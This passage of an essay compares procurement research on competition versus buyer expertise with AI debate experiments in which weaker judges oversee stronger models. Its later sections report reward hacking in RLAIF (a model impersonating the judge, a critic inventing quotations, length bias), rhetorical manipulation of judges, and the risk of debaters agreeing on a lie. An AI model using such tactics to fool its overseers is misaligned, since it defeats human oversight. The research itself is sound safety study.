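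Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, studied about 86,000 Defense Department contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. The share that officials advertised jumped from about 30% to 50% at the $25,000 threshold. Some officials seem to have kept their estimates just under that amount to avoid advertising, but correcting for this made little difference.

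Advertising added about 2.3 bids to an average of 3.5 and lowered prices at the time of award by 6%, or about $1,456 on a $25,000 contract. But among firms that won more than one contract, it also raised the share of contracts with cost overruns by 7.6 percentage points and the share with delays by 5.0 points, though the delay estimate is less precise.

To test whether bidders cut their prices and then skimped on the work, Carril and colleagues compared each firm's advertised contracts with its other ones. Within the same firm, advertising had almost no effect. Overruns were 2.2 points higher and delays 1.3 points lower, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Advertising mostly brought in different firms, often from further away, and they performed worse.

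The officials almost always had to choose the lowest acceptable quote. They told the economists that they had little discretion to reject one, except when a firm had plainly ignored the specification or was barred from government work. The rules require agencies to collect and use records of past performance only for much larger contracts, so an official might know that a distant firm was unreliable and still have to hire it. Through the contest, the buyer got a better price, which anyone can check, but less reliable service, because reliability was not part of the scoring.

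Carril and colleagues ranked products by complexity, measured by how much small contracts for them usually overran. Fuel and timber ranked near the bottom, and medical services and building operations near the top. The extra overruns and delays came almost entirely from the most complex quarter of products. Prices also fell most there, by 9.6%, compared with 4% in the simplest quarter.

Carril and colleagues then built a model of how firms decide whether to bid, and used it to combine the two effects. Advertising lowers the final cost of simple purchases but raises that of complex ones. They estimate that the cheapest policy would be to advertise nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones, saving about $104 million a year compared with the current rule. The private owners in Bajari and colleagues' Californian study already bought in much this way.

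When a contract is not advertised, an official decides whom to invite. Carril and colleagues did not measure these officials' skill, but the results suggest that their choices carry useful information. The firms they would have invited bid slightly higher than the newcomers and overran less. Replacing an official's knowledge of suppliers with an open contest does little harm when the product is fuel but a lot when it is a medical service. But some of the officials' preference for familiar firms was unrelated to price or performance. The model implies that an official would accept a price about 4.6% higher to raise a familiar firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points.

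How the buyer picks the winner may matter as much as how many firms bid. Carril and colleagues compare their results with those of Coviello and Mariniello (2014), who studied a similar advertising rule in Italy. There too, advertising brought more bids and lower prices, but it did not cause delays. Italian buyers rejected the lowest bids and chose one near the average, which may have kept out firms that promised too much. Each auction also drew about 36 bidders, so a few more made less difference.

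### The same item at different prices

Prices for services and construction are hard to compare because jobs differ. For standard goods, economists can check whether different officials pay different prices for the same item. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, did this with 16 million public purchases in Russia. They attribute 39% of the variation in the prices of narrowly defined items to the officials and organisations that did the buying. In a 2018 draft, Best and colleagues put the share at 60%, a figure that other economists have quoted.

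The 39% figure means that if all the buyers were equally effective, the variance of prices would fall by roughly 39% and the standard deviation by about 22%. It does not mean that bad buyers pay 39% too much. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) give a better idea of the money involved, estimating that Italian public buyers would spend 21% less on standard goods if they all paid what the buyer at the 10th percentile of prices paid.

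Competition should have the best chance of replacing expertise in purchases of standard goods, since many firms sell them and the buyer can easily compare prices. Large differences in the prices buyers pay for such goods are therefore strong evidence that a market doesn't make the buyer irrelevant. Best and colleagues found that the Russian buyers who paid less also did better on measures of quality, so they weren't simply buying worse goods. But price differences alone don't show what makes some buyers better, because an official who takes bribes will pay more than an honest one who knows no more about the product.

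Skill and competition are also hard to separate. In the 2018 draft, Best and colleagues reported that effective officials make it cheaper for firms to prepare and submit bids. An official who writes a clear specification and answers questions promptly may attract five bidders where a careless one attracts two. Some of the 39% may therefore come from stronger competition that skilled buyers created.

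### Whether skill matters less when more firms bid

None of these three teams set out to estimate *d*, though other economists may have done so. Decarolis and colleagues have a source of changes in competence, and Carril and colleagues have a source of changes in competition, but neither team studies both.

The closest result comes from Russia, where a rule gave domestic suppliers an advantage over foreign ones when the government compared bids. Best and colleagues found that the rule substantially improved purchases run by ineffective officials, but not those run by effective ones. A bidding rule can therefore make up for some of a buyer's weakness, possibly because ineffective officials attracted few bidders, so encouraging more domestic firms to bid could help more. If so, the result somewhat supports the first row of the table. But the rule changed which firms had an advantage as well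 as how many might bid, so it is not a clean test of competition.

Economists can't tell whether competition makes a buyer's competence less important just by comparing contracts that drew few bids with contracts that drew many. Skilled buyers attract more bids, and Carril and colleagues found that firms are less likely to bid on complex work. A contract with many bidders is therefore more likely to be simple and to have a skilled buyer. Competence might seem to matter less for these contracts only because the work was easy.

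A better test would combine the two American designs. Both teams used the same federal database, which records contracts of $3,000 or more, and the bureaus Decarolis and colleagues studied include several in the Air Force. An economist could check whether advertising a contract just above $25,000 does less harm in bureaus with high staff ratings, and whether high ratings help less when advertising brings in more bids. The ratings would still be crude, and there may be too few defence bureaus to detect anything but a large interaction.

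Even a good estimate would apply mainly to small purchases. The contracts in Carril and colleagues' study were all worth less than $40,000, and half of those in Decarolis and colleagues' were below $87,000. An office that buys cleaning services well may not know how to buy a telescope. Evidence from the two studies suggests that competition is a poorer substitute for judgement as purchases become more complex. That would make it poorer still for something like a warship, though neither study includes such a purchase.

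### Choosing a winner and managing the work

A debate judge only picks a winner, but the outcomes in Decarolis and colleagues' study depend on everything the office did. A competent office may have fewer overruns because it chose a better firm, wrote a clearer contract or answered the contractor's questions on time. Only choosing the firm resembles judging a debate.

Decarolis and colleagues think that a bureau's central staff matter more for designing the tender and its local staff more for managing the contract. The death of an employee in the state where the work took place did about as much harm as the death of a younger, well-paid employee anywhere in the bureau. This is weak evidence that both stages matter, and neither effect can be attributed to the choice of winner alone.

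In Carril and colleagues' model, 77% of the increase in overruns came from contracts going to a different type of firm. Choosing firms well could therefore prevent many overruns, but officials who must take the lowest acceptable quote get little chance to show whether they can choose well.

The officials' one real choice was whether to advertise contracts below the threshold. The model implies that letting them decide on every contract would produce lower final costs than advertising everything or nothing, but only for purchases of middling complexity. For the most complex ones, they would advertise too often. A predicted 10% fall in the award price made them 3.7 percentage points more likely to advertise, while a predicted 10% rise in overruns made them only 0.4 points less likely. Carril and colleagues suggest that officials may undervalue what happens after the award because, in some agencies,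 the person who awards a contract does not manage it. That person may never learn how the contract turned out.

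## Experiments in which weaker judges decide AI debates

Economists can't give identical contracts to a skilled buyer and a careless one, but researchers who study AI debate can show the same debate to two judges, or show one judge an answer with and without an opponent's criticism. They can also choose questions with known answers and count the judge's mistakes.

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues to the judge for one answer, as a sole supplier pitches to a buyer. If rivalry helps, judges should choose the right answer more often after a debate than after a consultancy.

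### Hidden evidence and missing expertise

The early results depended on how much the judge could see, according to the history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran short debates about long reading passages and found that the debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judge but not from the debaters, and debate then beat consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that strong AI debaters could help weaker AI judges in the same way, and that the judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the judge see everything the debaters saw, and debate no longer consistently beat simply asking the judge for an answer.

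A judge who can't see a passage lacks a fact that they would understand at once if they were shown it. For example, one quotation settles whether a character sold his farm before his brother died. This judge resembles Milgrom and Roberts's decision maker, who can check whatever the parties produce.

A judge who lacks expertise may still have all the facts. For example, they can read every line of a computer program and not notice that it fails when a list is empty. An opposing debater can tell them where to look, but they still have to work out what the program does with an empty list. People supervising highly capable AI systems will often be in this position, so experiments that hide nothing from the judge are more informative.

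### Five pairs of debaters and judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model, the proposer, solve a problem and argue for its solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed. Both then made their cases over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the proposer.

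The problems were 976 programming exercises and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw each problem and its solution in full. A computer could check each solution, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

This contest was less adversarial than the one Irving and colleagues proposed, because the critic could agree with the proposer, both could be right, and nobody trained either of them to win. The experiment therefore shows whether a judge benefits from an independent check, which is only part of what supporters of debate expect from rivalry.

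Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of a judge's score for recognising correct solutions and its score for recognising incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all 100 is right 70% of the time, but it scores 0.82 on the correct solutions and zero on the incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, consultancy → debate |
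|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

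The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the gains ranged from about 7 to 16 points. The changes for the last two pairs were too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiment could have missed a benefit of three to five points.

Where debate helped, it mostly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often in both. Fewer wrong approvals matter for training because a system rewarded for wrong answers learns to give more of them.

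### The critic's advantage and the judge's checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than a judge who saw only the solution, and after reading the critic's view the judge scored within three points of the critic. In the other two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough, since this was true of all the debating models, including the two whose criticism didn't help.

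Adding a critic also made the gpt-oss judge less careful. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem before reaching a correct verdict. It had done so 82% of the time when it heard only the proposer, but 31% of the time when a critic also took part. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony.

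Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is a hypothesis, since the experiment had only five pairs. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a careful judge would benefit from a mediocre critic, or a careless judge from an excellent one. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage before relying on debate, but a developer can do that only on problems with known answers.

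The judge's own problem-solving ability did not predict how much debate helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight on its own, and debate helped it a lot. The gpt-oss judge solved 59% of the programming exercises and gained nothing from debate. This fits Kelman's view that choosing a product takes different skills from making it. But the two judges also had different tasks, and checking a proposed rule against a few coloured grids is probably easier than following a program step by step.

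The benefit of debate came from having a critic examine the proposer's solution, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement scored as well as those who read the whole debate, and in the three successful pairs their verdicts agreed 94 to 99% of the time. A second advocate did not help either. When two consultants each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's, roughly as firms bid for a contract, one judge improved by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points and a weaker one did 5.6 points worse.

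### Replacing the judge with a better one

Elasky and colleagues also gave the transcripts from the first pair to a stronger judge, a model of the same size as the debaters.

| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge | Value of the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 | 11.3 points |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.4 points |

A better judge added 11 points when the AI had no opponent but almost nothing when it had one. This interaction between skill and competition, which the studies of federal contracts did not estimate, suggests that competition can replace skill. It is the most direct support for substitution from the debate experiments.

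This result comes from a judge that was already competent. The weaker judge could solve two-thirds of the exercises alone and checked nearly every solution. Debate did not help the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, on the same exercises, though its critic was also less able. Debate also seems to raise a judge only to about the critic's level, which may be why the stronger judge did no better than the weaker one.

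Part of the 14-point gain came from a badly instructed baseline. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example and find a specific input that made the program fail. When the researchers removed these instructions, the weaker judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score in debate barely changed. In cases where the judge had overruled two debaters who agreed that a solution was correct, it had often invented a counterexample, sometimes through an arithmetic error. Telling a judge to verify claims can do harm if the judge verifies them badly.

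### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested debate on people, who made 507 decisions. Participants had to say which of two statements was true about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants answered, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

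Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant, and confidence increased.

Debate is supposed to help judges like these, who knew far less than the debaters and in many cases held mistaken beliefs. The evidence that it can replace expertise is still modest. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the true accuracy after debate between roughly 47 and 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct, and the two groups finished only nine points apart.

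The participants had some sense of when they were right. After debates, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but at that threshold it would discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges answering the same questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0%, which could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when it held the true belief, but reduced its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1% when it held the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5 to 20.2%.

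The larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so debate had little to add. The instructed beliefs are also a poor imitation of human ones, because the models were told to answer from the assigned perspective but also to abandon it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept its assigned false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

Kenton's 2024 study suggested that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind. The AI judges roughly fit this pattern. Human judges may not, since they were presumably the furthest behind and still benefited from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* treats the comparison as tentative because people differ from AI models in more than ability.

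### Letting the debaters agree

Weak judges may do better if the two systems stop competing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In what they call disagreement resolution, the models looked for the exact point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Two much weaker models acted as judges.

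| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Judges' accuracy was 49.2% with debate, compared with 19.6% without it. One of the two models' answers was always right, so picking between them at random would have scored 50%. The judges seem to have learned nothing from the arguments beyond which two answers to consider. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, averaged about 47% after debates here and also fell to near chance in the experiment on little-known science.

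Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of models. Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger judges with one of the pairs. Cooperation led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points with the others. On these questions, debate seems to require a judge who can follow the arguments.

Cooperation doesn't supply that skill either, because it leaves the judge few disagreements to settle. The two models ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and the judge then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy was essentially the same as theirs. The more accurate model of each pair, working alone, was right on 64.6% of the questions. A judge who knew which model that was and always believed it would have done slightly better than the actual judge did.

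Jiang and colleagues assume that the models try to reach the truth, and say that a dishonest model would be about equally dangerous in debate or cooperation. That seems to understate the risk of cooperation, because a judge who accepts nearly every agreement offers no protection against two systems that agree on a lie. Jiang and colleagues also didn't train their debaters, who therefore hadn't practised finding the objection that a weak judge would understand.

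### Training on the judge's verdicts

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared training a model through debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model learns from rewards set by an AI judge. Such training can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the task well.

The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

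In the baseline, the model played Alice, who submitted a solution. The judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was right, and her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In debate, the model also played Bob, who wrote a criticism before the judge voted and received the remaining share. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. One player's gain was therefore the other's loss, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

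In the baseline, Alice's rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In one training run described in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), an even more careless judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that broke off unfinished and nearly all the complete wrong answers.

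Adding Bob kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for right answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and direct reward. After the peak, accuracy held up with debate but fell in the baseline. This difference is more important, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

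In this experiment, the judge stayed the same while the model it supervised became more capable than the judge, and having an opponent argue against the model kept the judge's verdicts useful. This supports the idea that rivalry can replace a judge's expertise, in the case of a judge who could already solve two-thirds of the problems.

### When another round helps

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words. It could no longer solve most of the problems itself, and Alice hacked it faster. Adding Bob's criticism helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob helped more, although the extra round had not helped the normal judge. With the reply, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as ordinary debate under the normal judge.

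Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they were labelling finished answers and their critics had not been trained to win. Bob was trained to win, and under the weakened judge he bluffed constantly, making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Rebuttals are more useful when the critic is lying, because Alice can point out that a quotation is invented.

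The extra round therefore made up for some of the judge's missing skill. Alice used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, but judges still paid more attention to the mathematics than they did without her reply.

Rivalry also seems to work only when both sides learn together. When the researchers used a critic that did not change during training, the results were no better than the baseline's. Kenton and colleagues report that in 2026 Gould and colleagues imitated training by picking the best of many attempts, and found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic's arguments added little. Picking among attempts isn't the same as learning from them, so the two results may not conflict.

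Two further tests bear on whether a debater with something to hide would stay quiet. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and, in some runs, told Bob to mislead the judge. Alice soon ignored the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This result is encouraging for cases where a system's preferences are weak, but training can remove an instruction much more easily than a goal the system has learned.

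In the other test, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too erratic for Bob to learn from. A rival may know of a flaw and have an incentive to point it out, but still lose because the judge doesn't accept the point.

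### How debaters learn to exploit the judge

The successful debates all limited Bob to 150 words or fewer. In preliminary experiments without a limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless a developer restricts the players. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a judge who doesn't know the subject.

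Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues got a less favourable result in 2026 when they trained debaters on easier maths problems. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems, which the model could already solve before training unless the researchers restricted its reasoning.

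A person may be no harder to exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick:

- anchoring the reader on information from early in the case
- adding length
- relying on logical fallacies
- using professional-sounding jargon.

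Both sides had to keep to the facts of the story.

Compared with an even contest, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. A debater was therefore about 17 points more likely to win when it used a trick than when its opponent did. The four tricks had similar effects, of 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each one to show that any single trick works.

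Liu and colleagues rewrote the manipulating side's arguments but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out a false choice or empty jargon. They also kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the sample was selected for success. But a trained debater would search beyond these four techniques for whatever works best on its judge. The result shows that an argument between two sides doesn't automatically cancel out bad rhetoric, but it gives little evidence about how well a good opponent could expose it.

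Persuasion is a greater worry because AI systems can be more persuasive than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations about policy and charity. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

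Much of the AI systems' advantage came from writing more. They wrote about 294 words per reply, while the human debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained themselves by practising against AI. Kenton and colleagues' word limits worked against an AI judge's similar tendency to favour longer replies.

Knowledge offered some protection, as the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But each conversation had only one persuader, which makes it closer to consultancy than debate, and the policy questions had no answer key. The results show how far an unopposed advocate can move a judge, but not whether an equally persuasive opponent would move the judge back towards the truth.

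### Juries

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that using a diverse jury instead of a single judge might reduce this risk. They predicted that adding jurors wouldn't help if the jurors shared a bias.

A debater that can choose its claim makes this worse. Suppose it finds a false claim that 70% of possible jurors believe. Even if jurors decide independently, a majority of three will side with the debater 78% of the time, and a majority of seven 87%. Voting improves accuracy on questions that most people get right but reduces it on questions that most get wrong, so a debater has a reason to steer the argument towards popular errors.

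*Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested some of these ideas and found that voting worked best for people. When the researchers combined people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident votes, accuracy was 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Voting did not reliably help panels of AI judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion among copies of one model mostly led judges in the minority to adopt the majority view, and they did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

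Mixed panels did better. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different demographic profiles, so it's unclear whether the models or the profiles made the difference.

A panel of only the best judges tends to lack variety. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that the best panel of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Correlated errors also affect rival debaters.

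The jury results suggest that debate can replace some of a human judge's expertise, since non-experts did better as a group than individually. But the researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, and the debaters did not know what the jurors believed. A debater that had learned which false claims most people accept would be much harder for the same jury to judge.
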